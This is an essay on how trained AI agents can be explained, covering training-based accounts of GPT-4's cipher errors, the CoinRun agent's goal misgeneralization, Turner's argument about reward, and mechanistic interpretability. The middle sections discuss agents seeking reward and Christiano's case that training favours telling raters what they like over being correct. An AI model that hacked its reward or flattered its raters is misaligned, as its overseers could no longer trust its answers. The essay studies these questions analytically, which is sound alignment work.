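Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. When a model decodes a rot-13 message, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ is the probability that a given sentence would produce that message. It should be 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so $P(\text{output})$, the probability of the sentence in general, should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. For example, a network might estimate $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ as 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one. If both sentences are equally common, the network will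 rate the correct one 90 times as likely as the wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common, the network will rate it about 11 times as likely as the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues claim that this calculation describes the problem a language model was trained to solve, so a model that has learned to solve that problem well should make the errors the calculation implies. They don't claim that the model actually does the calculation.

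They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's models from 2023, on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks, such as shifting letters or reversing a list of words, had a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. To vary the probability of the answers, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made less likely versions by replacing some words with unexpected ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words of those versions to make a third set that was even less likely. After both steps, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

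GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, it got 97% right when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, highlight a simpler case from the same experiments. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

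GPT-4 also did much better on common tasks than on similar rare ones:

| Common task | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
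| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |

The cipher result is hard to explain in any other way. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but below 3% with every shift except 1, 3 and 13, which are the ones people write about. If it had learned the general procedure, we would expect it to manage a shift of 2 as well. Sorting numbers was a useful check because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both (82% and 80%).

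One exception is that GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, but they had no way to check.

A behaviourist could have predicted, without appealing to purpose, that networks do better at what they have practised more. The effect of likely answers is more distinctive, because it follows from the nature of next-word prediction and not just from the amount of practice. The comparisons between common and rare tasks are also only correlations, since McCoy and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4 with more examples of a shift of 2. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides some of the missing experimental evidence, using training runs that differ only in how often one added task appears. Models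 learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned the rare ones much better. Size is part of the architecture, so two of the three factors had the expected kind of effect when the experimenters controlled them directly.

### Models trained to reason

Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the training of language models. An early example was OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement to work through a problem in a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

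o1 did much better, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely. Its accuracy at decoding a cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It scored about the same on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, but often so close to 100% that any difference would have been hard to detect. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. When the sentences were unlikely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also tended to produce more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers. It was nearly perfect on both versions of the acronym task (100% and 99.9%), but used far more reasoning to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters.

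On their interpretation, reinforcement learning made o1 good at step-by-step procedures, and next-word prediction left it sensitive to probability. They conclude that a complete teleological analysis has to account for every kind of optimisation that developers applied to a system. This matters for language-model agents, whose developers may reward them for finishing tasks, pleasing users and following rules, in addition to training them on next-word prediction.

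Later results suggest that the gaps between common and rare ciphers have shrunk. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on all 25 shifts. When simply told to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 79.5% overall, and o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 98.4% on its highest setting. A model that could handle only three shifts would have scored about 12%. But every answer was a single word from the most likely group, so this experiment can't show whether o3-mini still has trouble with unlikely answers.

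Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for a preference directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any answer, yet each model favoured some shifts over others. One of Google's Gemma models strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3. But the three models had different preferences, so how often each shift appears on the web could not have predicted all of them.

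McCoy and colleagues argued that some cases of these tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do the tasks. Better models therefore don't refute the claim, but they make it less useful. If a model gets nearly everything right, knowing which cases are harder for it helps mainly on problems difficult enough to cause errors.

### The same three factors for an agent trained by reward

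The three factors apply easily to the coin agent. Its training task was to earn reward, its training distribution was a set of levels that all had the coin at the far right, and its architecture was a network that turns images into action probabilities. Someone who says that the agent "was trained to get the coin" has mentioned only the first factor, and even that description is incomplete, because the quantity that training increases already includes the distribution:

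$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\ell} D(\ell) \, R(\pi, \ell).$$

Here $R(\pi, \ell)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns on level $\ell$, and $D(\ell)$ is how often that level comes up in training. The sum $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward over training. Levels with the coin in the middle have $D(\ell) = 0$, so a policy's behavior on them doesn't affect $J$. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand wall can therefore have the same $J$ but behave differently on those levels.

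A full teleological explanation therefore reveals a risk that the weaker version misses. An engineer who knows both $R$ and $D$ can see, before testing the agent, that training never penalised ignoring the coin's position, so moving the coin is an obvious thing to try. McCoy and colleagues describe similar mismatches in humans, where behaviour persists after the environment changes. People evolved a taste for fatty food when it was scarce, and the same taste harms them when doughnuts are everywhere.

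The warning alone isn't enough to predict what the agent will do instead. If several policies earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on chance and on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. The goal misgeneralization experiments investigate which policy agents learn in such cases, and the behavioural selection model, a proposal about the motives of AI systems, is an attempt to reason about this in advance.

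Some evidence suggests that the training distribution influences both how a network solves a problem and how often it succeeds. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), networks learned about orderings of items. When a few orderings dominated the training, the networks became better at recalling familiar orderings and worse at working out new ones from the information they were given. A simple model had predicted this by comparing the resources needed to learn an ordering once with those needed to work it out each time. In a wide middle range, though, the networks did well at both, so the distribution didn't always determine which strategy they learned.

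We can also predict a great deal about an agent from the reward itself. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained small networks to identify a hidden target by consulting tools, each of which gave uncertain evidence and carried a penalty. Some networks were rewarded only at the end, for reaching a correct answer with little penalty. Others were rewarded at each step for immediate progress. The optimal policy for the final reward plans several steps ahead, while the optimal policy for the step-by-step reward is short-sighted, and the trained networks behaved accordingly.

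Wu and colleagues then varied a number $\gamma$ that sets how much credit an action receives for later progress. At $\gamma = 0$ only immediate progress counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ the best policy plans ahead. They calculated which actions each version of the reward would favour in a set of test situations. The favoured actions changed from mostly short-sighted to mostly far-sighted between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, and the trained networks' behaviour changed in the same range. The contrast between the two basic rewards also appeared in a small pretrained language model, and it persisted when Wu and colleagues reworded the tool descriptions.

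This is about as good as a prediction from reward gets, and the training distribution helps to explain why. Wu and colleagues randomised the tools' reliability, the costs and the budgets in each episode, so no fixed sequence of tool calls could do well. No incidental feature reliably accompanied reward, as the wall at the end of a CoinRun level did. However, they compared the networks with only a short list of candidate policies, and they say that a close match in behaviour does not identify the algorithm inside.

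### Leftovers from training

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra also thinks researchers need to know about training, but for a different reason. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises researchers who examine only the finished network and then make up a plausible story about what each part is for. She compares them to Europeans before Darwin, who believed that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was showing hospitality to a guest. Because they knew nothing of how the cuckoo's habits evolved, they could not easily see that the bird had been tricked.

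Saphra's best example, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), concerns networks that classify images. Many contain units that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Researchers who prevented such units from developing during training found that the networks performed better, so the presence of a cat unit doesn't show that the network needs it to recognise cats. The units may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having developed early in training and then stayed.

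The experiment shows that networks can do the task without these units, but a normally trained network is a different network and may still rely on them, even if it would have done better without them. To find out whether the finished network relies on its cat unit, researchers would have to interfere with that network. Saphra warns that this can mislead too, since switching off one unit may disrupt others that interact with it. She recommends also checking whether a structure and an ability appear at the same time. In one kind of language model, performance on difficult grammar improved sharply right after a certain internal structure formed, which is better evidence of a connection than either observation alone.

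Saphra's argument is often a reason to study training, but it does not support teleological explanation in particular. She appeals to the course of training (what formed when, and what it replaced), while McCoy and colleagues appeal to its target (what training rewarded, and on which examples). In Tinbergen's terms, her question is about development and theirs is about function. A careless appeal to the target can also get the cat units wrong. If networks do better without these units, it is false that "the network has cat units because the task requires them", however well that explanation fits the finished network, and the units could be by-products of training.

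One of her own projects raises a further difficulty. When her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, the classifiers fell into distinct groups that handled new kinds of text differently. Saphra worried that one group might be an earlier stage of the other. Versions saved during training showed that some classifiers moved to the better group, but others became more settled in the worse one. The task was the same in every run, so what the classifiers were trained to do can't by itself explain why a particular one ended up in the worse group.

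### Are these explanations just-so stories?

Biologists call an evolutionary explanation a "just-so story" when it sounds right but nobody has tested it. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which include an account of how the leopard got his spots. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming that nearly every trait is an adaptation, and of replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. McCoy and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that teleological explanations can be incomplete or misleading.

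When we explain a trained agent by its training, we risk fitting the explanation to whatever the agent did. The coin agent ran past the moved coin, and someone can say that it did so because running right led to reward. If it had gone to the coin, someone could have said that it did so because training rewarded reaching coins. An explanation that would have fitted either result explains neither very well. The three factors make it easier to explain any result this way, because when the training task fails to predict a behaviour, someone can always attribute the failure to the distribution or the architecture.

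The usual reply is that a teleological explanation is justified by making predictions that could easily turn out false. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions before testing them, and few people would have guessed that a system able to decode shifts of 1 and 3 would fail at 2. If GPT-4 had made many mistakes but done equally well on all shifts, that would have counted against the account. Wu and colleagues' prediction could also have failed. They calculated a range of $\gamma$ in which the networks' behaviour should change, but it could have changed outside that range or not at all.

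Not every result in this literature meets that standard. When GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than the frequency of that shift implied, McCoy and colleagues suggested that its training text might have been different, which is the kind of after-the-fact fix that Gould and Lewontin criticized. The o1 study was also a weaker test than the original. Before giving the results, McCoy and colleagues said that training on reasoning might remove the sensitivity to probability or that next-word prediction might preserve it, and either outcome would have fit the teleological approach. A stronger test would have predicted how much of the effect should remain.

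The three factors do let us predict that coin agents trained only with the coin at the far right will not reliably go to it when it is elsewhere. This prediction could have been wrong, because the network might have learned to track the coin anyway, as one might expect from the reward alone. Predicting that the agent will run to the wall, rather than stop or wander, also requires knowing something about the network.

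## The case for explaining agents by how they work inside

Once training is over, an agent's next action depends on its weights, on what it observes and, if it samples its actions, on chance. Past rewards affect that action only through the changes they made to the weights. Supporters of mechanistic explanation therefore want to know what those weights compute. They draw on an argument about what reward does during training and on a philosophy-of-science account of what it takes to explain how a system works.

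### What reward does to a network

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximize a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the broader idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of some reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a capable agent trained by reward won't necessarily try to get reward. Even if some reward function could express any given goal, training on that function might not produce an agent with that goal.

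One of his examples is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The robot acts as it does because of computations in its network, such as recognising rubbish and steering the arm towards it.
2. When the person presses the button, the update changes the weights so that the robot is more likely to act that way in similar situations.
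3. Computations about rubbish are enough to produce the rewarded action. The robot doesn't also need to compute anything about the button.
4. Training can therefore produce a capable robot that never aims at reward, and anyone who thinks it will aim at reward has to explain how computations about reward got started and came to control its actions.

Turner allows that someone who already eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding will have that motive strengthened when the reward arrives. But most of the thoughts that lead up to a bite of pizza are about friends, the shop and the slice, and reward strengthens those too.

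On Turner's view, the robot has no reason to seize the button even if it later works out what the button does. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press it again, and nothing in its training has made it want that. If the robot wants rubbish in bins, it can foresee that pressing the button would lead it to stop collecting rubbish, which is a reason to leave the button alone. This last step relies on two strong assumptions, that the robot already has a stable goal and that it can predict how further training would change it.

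Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Because this definition covers only the agent's behavior, an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. To test whether an agent meets it, researchers need situations that force this choice, and ordinary training may contain none.

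He also thinks that a reward function, which engineers often treat as a statement of how good each outcome is, is better understood as a schedule for reinforcing some behaviour over other behaviour. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Engineers already use reward to reinforce behaviour when they add small rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, even though they don't value that progress for itself.

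Some theorems do guarantee that learning ends in a policy with the highest possible reward. They typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would eventually take it, even if it were on the other side of the world.

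He has narrowed the argument since publishing it. He originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later said this isn't true in general, because updates can also build new ones. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the one Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun. Model-free methods don't learn to predict the consequences of actions and plan with those predictions. He also notes in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations are there to reinforce, but he doesn't analyse that case.

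One of Turner's replies is weaker than the rest. Asked why an untrained agent wouldn't happen to think that putting rubbish away leads to reward, he asks why an agent in a blue room wouldn't equally think that putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue. But reward arrives only when the robot succeeds, whereas the wall is blue either way, so an agent that can observe its rewards would learn something useful from them that it couldn't learn from the wall.

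### The two jobs of reward

Part of the difficulty is that people give the same number, the reward, two roles. It provides the signal that updates the agent, and it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to obtain. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx separates these roles in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026).

He illustrates the updating job with temporal-difference learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward to come from each state $s$. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, it corrects the estimate by

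$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s).$$

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1, and all its estimates start at 0. Then $\delta = 1$, and the estimate for the sound rises to 1. The next time, $\delta = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The cheese is still worth 1, but the mouse learns nothing more from it.

To guide learning, a reward signal in an animal should be simple and innate, like the taste of high-calorie food. Such a signal is a poor candidate for what people ultimately want. If people ultimately wanted the signal, they would value love and science only as means to stimulation, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. Some theorists say instead that reward is the achievement of a person's own goals, such as their children's well-being. But people learn many of those goals, and that learning seems to need a target already in place.

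De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, which the mind estimates and aims at. He compares this to vision, where light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but the person sees the object, not the retina. Someone who knows that a signal is artificial can discount it, as they would an optical illusion. Evidence can also mislead systematically. For example, a learner whose reward signal is sugar won't correctly estimate what is healthy to eat.

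De Font-Reaulx's theory is mainly about people and animals. As he says, theorists in standard reinforcement learning assume that reward does both jobs. In CoinRun the 10 points certainly do the updating, but it's an open question whether anything in the trained network does the other job. De Font-Reaulx and Turner both reject the inference from one job to the other, but de Font-Reaulx thinks the mind has a single target that all its motives track, and Turner's argument doesn't require one. In the comments on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo recommends the simpler precaution of specifying whether one means the training algorithm's target or the trained policy's.

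### Two robots with the same training record

A small example shows how much a record of rewards can leave out. In each episode, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and chooses once whether to go left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charger at one end. The charger changes ends between episodes, but in training a red lamp always hangs above it.

Let $c$ be +1 if the charger is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $l$ give the position of the lamp in the same way. The robot's policy has one weight for each:

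$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c c + w_l l)}}.$$

Robot A begins training with $w_c = 2$ and $w_l = -2$, and robot B begins with the two values swapped. Since $c = l$ throughout training, the weights cancel and both robots start out choosing at random. The policy-gradient updates for $w_c$ and $w_l$ are proportional to $c$ and $l$ by the same factor, so every update adds the same amount to both weights. If the robots happen to make the same random choices, they get the same rewards and updates. Suppose training adds 2 to each weight.

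| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for charger and lamp before training | 2 and −2 | −2 and 2 |
| Change during training | +2 and +2 | +2 and +2 |
| Weights after training | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Goes to the charger when the lamp is above it | 98% | 98% |
| Goes to the charger when the lamp is at the other end | 98% | 2% |

Robot A follows the charger and robot B follows the lamp. Their observations, actions, rewards and updates were identical, so no one could tell from that record which robot was which, but we can tell from their weights. The difference does have a past cause, their starting weights, but nothing selected those weights. Even before training, each robot would have responded to a moved lamp as it does now.

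The example is artificial because engineers usually start networks with small random weights, which would make the robots less extreme, and because a real network has no weight labelled "lamp". An experimenter could find the difference by moving the lamp, without opening either robot. But they would have to think of moving it, and someone who had inspected the weights would already know that the lamp was worth testing.

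### Parts, activities and organisation

Reading off two labelled weights is easy. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza draws on philosophers of science known as the new mechanists to say what would count as doing the same for a large network. The new mechanists define a mechanism as a set of parts that carry out activities and are organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Explaining why something happens then means explaining how those parts bring it about.

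This is close to Cummins's functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities. A mechanist also wants to know which part has each of them. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as a set of connected activities that researchers repeat as they learn more:

- Decomposition breaks what the system does into simpler sub-tasks.
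- Localisation assigns each sub-task to a part of the system.
- Recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the original behaviour.

In the main example, researchers traced how an image classifier detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same steps. The hand-built network responded to images in much the same way as the original.

The parts that explain how a network works may not be the units and layers that programmers specify. Training determines which groups of these work together, and a single unit may take part in several unrelated tasks. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend studying a complex network as biologists study an organism, rather than as engineers study a machine they designed.

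Observation alone can't establish what a part does. Rabiza appeals to the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the second by some other route. In the corridor, the lamp's position predicts both robots' choices equally well during training, so we can't tell from the correlation which robot uses the lamp. If someone sets the lamp weight to zero, robot A carries on as before, and robot B starts choosing at random.

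Some mechanists would deny that a neural network is a mechanism. They require a complete account of physical parts, but a network is a mathematical object, and the chips that run it usually contain nothing corresponding to an individual unit. Rabiza replies that an explanation can be a "mechanism sketch", which describes what the parts do and leaves out the hardware. This omission is harmless unless the hardware affects the result, as it might in a self-driving car whose processor is too slow. It seems safe to leave out the chips when explaining why a robot follows a lamp.

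### Why safety might require it

Kästner and Crook think this sort of explanation is needed for safety in particular. Developers can test a system before releasing it, but they can't test every input it may receive. Many tools in explainable AI explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the answer. A collection of such highlights doesn't show how the system works as a whole, so it gives little guidance about how the system will handle new kinds of input.

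Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the Internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP can classify the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these units made the mistake easy to explain and let the researchers expect similar mistakes with other objects, which would be dangerous in an airport scanner.

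The example suggests that looking inside is useful, but it doesn't show that nothing else would have worked. Someone who thought about CLIP's training might have guessed that words in a picture would matter, since captions often repeat them. That guess wouldn't have established that a label could outweigh a clearly visible apple. Finding the units wouldn't have established this either, unless someone also measured their influence.

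Knowing only part of a mechanism also limits what we can predict. We can tell from Robot B's weights that it will follow the lamp, but not whether it will follow an orange lamp, or a red coat hanging at the wrong end. That depends on how $l$ is computed from the camera image, which the example does not explain. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic knowledge will not let us precisely predict everything a system does once people start using it, but they claim that it generalises better than explanations of single decisions do.

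### Choosing the parts and the level

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network has no single correct set of parts, though researchers sometimes talk of carving one at its joints as if it did. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and each of these levels has its own mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and the thing to be explained in another, where the parts are the channels that let ions through its membrane. The lower level isn't more real or more mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would judge a division into parts by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, which depends on what those people want to do.

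Even the two-weight robots can be divided up in more than one way. An engineer could describe each robot by the sum of its two weights and the difference between them, instead of by a charger weight and a lamp weight. The sum alone determines what the robot does when the lamp and charger are together, and the difference alone determines what it does when they are apart. This description is better for studying training, because training raised the sum from 0 to 4 in both robots and never changed the difference. The original weights are more convenient for predicting what will happen if the lamp detector breaks. Neither description is the only correct one, but the choice between them isn't arbitrary, because an experiment could refute either.

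Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between studying the inside of a network and studying its behaviour. Unusual errors can suggest which algorithm a system uses, and a part has a role only if it affects what the whole system does. A researcher who has found a unit that tracks the lamp, but hasn't checked whether it affects the robot's choices, doesn't yet have a mechanistic explanation of anything the robot does.

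They also warn that researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the network and for the thing in the world that it stands for. "The robot has a lamp feature" might mean that some pattern of activity plays a certain role, or that the pattern represents lamps and not, say, anything red. Evidence for the first claim isn't automatically evidence for the second.

### Agents that do track reward

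Agents that plan are an obvious counterexample to Turner's argument. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, looks ahead through possible moves and prefers those with the best estimated chance of winning, and it is rewarded for winning. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* concludes that such a program optimizes for reward. Turner agrees that some agents do, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. AlphaGo's case is debatable because its estimates come partly from a trained network that can misjudge who is winning. To the extent that AlphaGo relies on that network, it aims at reward only as well as the network predicts it.

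Even when restricted to model-free training, the claim has exceptions. In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern describes a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A simple network with no input learns by policy gradient to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left forever. A second network, trained the same way, has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the rewards are swapped from time to time during training. Once its weights are fixed, it still responds to a swap, pulling the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, before it switches. The training method did no planning, but it produced a network that responds to rewards as they arrive.

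This example refutes any argument that a network can't pursue reward because its training method doesn't. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because the task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so getting reward and succeeding at the task are the same thing. Gwern also points out that once the network has solved the problem, it could be replaced by a rule that needs very little compute, which repeats the last choice if it has been well rewarded recently and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the switching can't tell whether the network estimates the probability of a swap or just counts failures, which is also a reason to look inside the network.

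The alignment researcher Wei Dai suggests how a more capable agent might come to seek reward. In a comment on Turner's essay, he imagines an agent that receives its reward as an input, grows curious about it and wonders whether to try to increase it. Any update that made the agent more inclined to try would bring in more reward, so training would favor that inclination. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replies that the training algorithm can reinforce only what the agent has tried. Others answer that training also changes how an agent behaves in situations related to the ones it has met, which might be enough to make it seek reward. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes is reluctant to generalize about all agents produced by "reinforcement learning", because the term covers such varied methods.

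### Reward as the reason a policy exists

Researchers keep the training methods that produce high-scoring agents and drop the others, and within a training run the updates tend to increase reward. One can therefore argue that reward explains why researchers have a policy of this kind to study, whatever computations it contains.

Turner grants that training selects for reward, but denies that the resulting agent must aim at reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. The same is true of the corridor robots, with the lamp in place of the red object.

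Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, challenges the weakest part of this reply in his comments on the essay. He argues that the equality holds only if reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does in practice. Suppose human raters score an agent's answers and sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds convincing. An agent that predicts what the raters will like then gets more reward than one that tries to be correct, so training should gradually favour it. Byrnes replies that higher reward is only one of the factors that determine which policy emerges. For example, many training methods penalise complicated solutions, and an agent that came to care about the task early in training might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

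So the disagreement depends on how often reward and task differ during training, and by how much. In CoinRun they never differed, and the updates gave no advantage to an agent that pursued the points. With human raters they often do. Turner would still reason about selection, but mainly to think of ways an agent could go wrong. He would then ask whether training could plausibly build the computations that each of them requires.

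### Explanations that nobody can follow

A complete list of an agent's weights is in one sense a perfect mechanistic explanation, since it determines everything the agent will do, but a human reader learns nothing from it. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could shorten such a list much without losing what makes the network capable. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion weights.

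Kästner and Crook answer that researchers can look for patterns instead of going through the weights one by one, and the same pattern often recurs many times in a network. The curve-detecting circuit has more than 50,000 weights, yet the researchers who studied it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. An explanation well above the level of weights can also be useful. And unlike neuroscientists, people who study networks can record everything and repeat any experiment exactly.

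Rabiza is less confident. The work on curves reached only the fifth layer of a 22-layer network. In another of his examples, researchers at Anthropic broke a language model's activity into understandable pieces, but that model had a single layer, while GPT-3 has 96. In some systems, each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that there may be no useful way to separate them. He thinks researchers may then have to explain a network by its overall pattern of connections. He adds that an explanation an engineer can use may mean nothing to the person whose loan or diagnosis the system decides.

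Kästner and Crook hope that findings from one network will carry over to the next, so that researchers won't have to start from scratch each time. They base this partly on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that systems able to do the same hard task probably work in similar ways. If that is right, mechanistic research becomes more feasible because hard tasks limit how differently systems can work. Where the research still takes a lot of time and resources, Kästner and Crook see some benefit in the delay. They suggest that it may be reasonable to require some mechanistic explanation before anyone adopts an AI system whose effects would be serious and hard to reverse, which would also give slow political institutions time to respond. That is a reason to wait for an explanation, but it doesn't make researchers more likely to find one.

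## The case for using both kinds of explanation

Even with a complete mechanistic explanation of the coin agent, down to the features that make it run right, researchers could still ask why training produced a network that responds to those features. To answer, they would have to say where the coins were in the training levels. Pluralists conclude that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, one about why training produced a particular connection in the network and the other about how that connection affects the computation behind the agent's behavior. On this view, the explanations compete only when someone uses one to answer the other's question.

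People use one kind of explanation to answer a question that needs the other. If an engineer reasons that coins earned reward, so the agent will go to a moved coin, the engineer is using a fact about training to settle how the network works. A researcher makes the opposite mistake by finding cat units in an image classifier and concluding that the task must have required them.

### Several kinds of function in one science

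Many philosophers of biology accept both selected-effect functions and causal-role functions. They often divide the two between sciences, with evolutionary biologists studying selected effects and physiologists, geneticists and neuroscientists studying causal roles. Garson argues in *How to be a function pluralist* that each science uses both.

People who favour the division point out that biologists in many fields discuss functions without mentioning selection. Garson replies that this proves little. A biologist who studies how eyespots protect butterflies today may still think that a function is whatever selection favoured, and may be watching living butterflies because that is the easiest way to find out what it favoured. Garson also draws on Neander, who argues that because no two bodies are alike, physiologists generalise by describing a body in which every part works properly. Neander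 thinks selection gives a very good account of what "properly" means.

Garson's main objection is that evolution isn't the only kind of selection. If a newborn kitten loses the sight of one eye, most cells in its visual cortex end up responding only to the other eye, because the more active connections from the working eye displace the rest. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, since kittens raised in darkness keep the normal connections from both eyes. Garson holds that a surviving connection has the function of transmitting visual information because that is why it survived. The function arose within weeks in a single animal, so a neuroscientist can ask about selected effects without doing evolutionary biology. He treats trial-and-error learning similarly. If an animal repeats a behaviour because it brings food, the behaviour has acquired the function of producing that reward.

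The equivalent division for trained agents would leave teleological explanation to the people who train them and mechanistic explanation to the people who study the finished network. If Garson is right, this won't work, because a single researcher often needs both. "This unit is for detecting coins" may mean that the unit detects coins now, or that training kept the unit because it detected coins. If the unit turns out to be a by-product of training, only the first claim can be true.

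Garson's rule is that scientists are committed to selected effects when they use "function" to explain why a part exists or to allow that it can malfunction. Otherwise they mean causal roles. He admits that many cases are ambiguous and that the rule rests on disputed premises. For example, Conley's account of malfunction doesn't appeal to history.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A person's reason for wanting an explanation also affects which kind is useful. Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do:

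| Stance | What the prediction relies on | When it fails | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The program, and the job of each part | A part breaks down | Someone redesigning the computer |
| Physical | The state of the hardware and the laws of nature | Rarely in principle, but the calculation is usually hopeless | Someone repairing it |
| Intentional | The computer's supposed goals and information, and the assumption that it will choose the best move | The program has a weakness and chooses a worse move | An opponent |

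Dennett thinks people can switch between stances without contradicting themselves. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

The design stance is harder to adopt toward a trained network than toward a radio. A radio engineer's circuit diagram shows what each part does and what it is for, because the engineer chose each part for its job. Nobody has such a diagram for the coin agent. Mechanistic researchers try to draw one by examining the network, while researchers who take the teleological approach try to infer parts of it from the agent's training.

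Using the intentional stance requires some reason to think that the system is well designed. Dennett imagines finding strange creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection has shaped them, visitors can work out what the creatures need, attribute suitable goals to them and expect them to act sensibly. Reward training gives a similar reason to attribute to the coin agent the goal of getting the coin, but predictions based on that goal fail once the coin moves.

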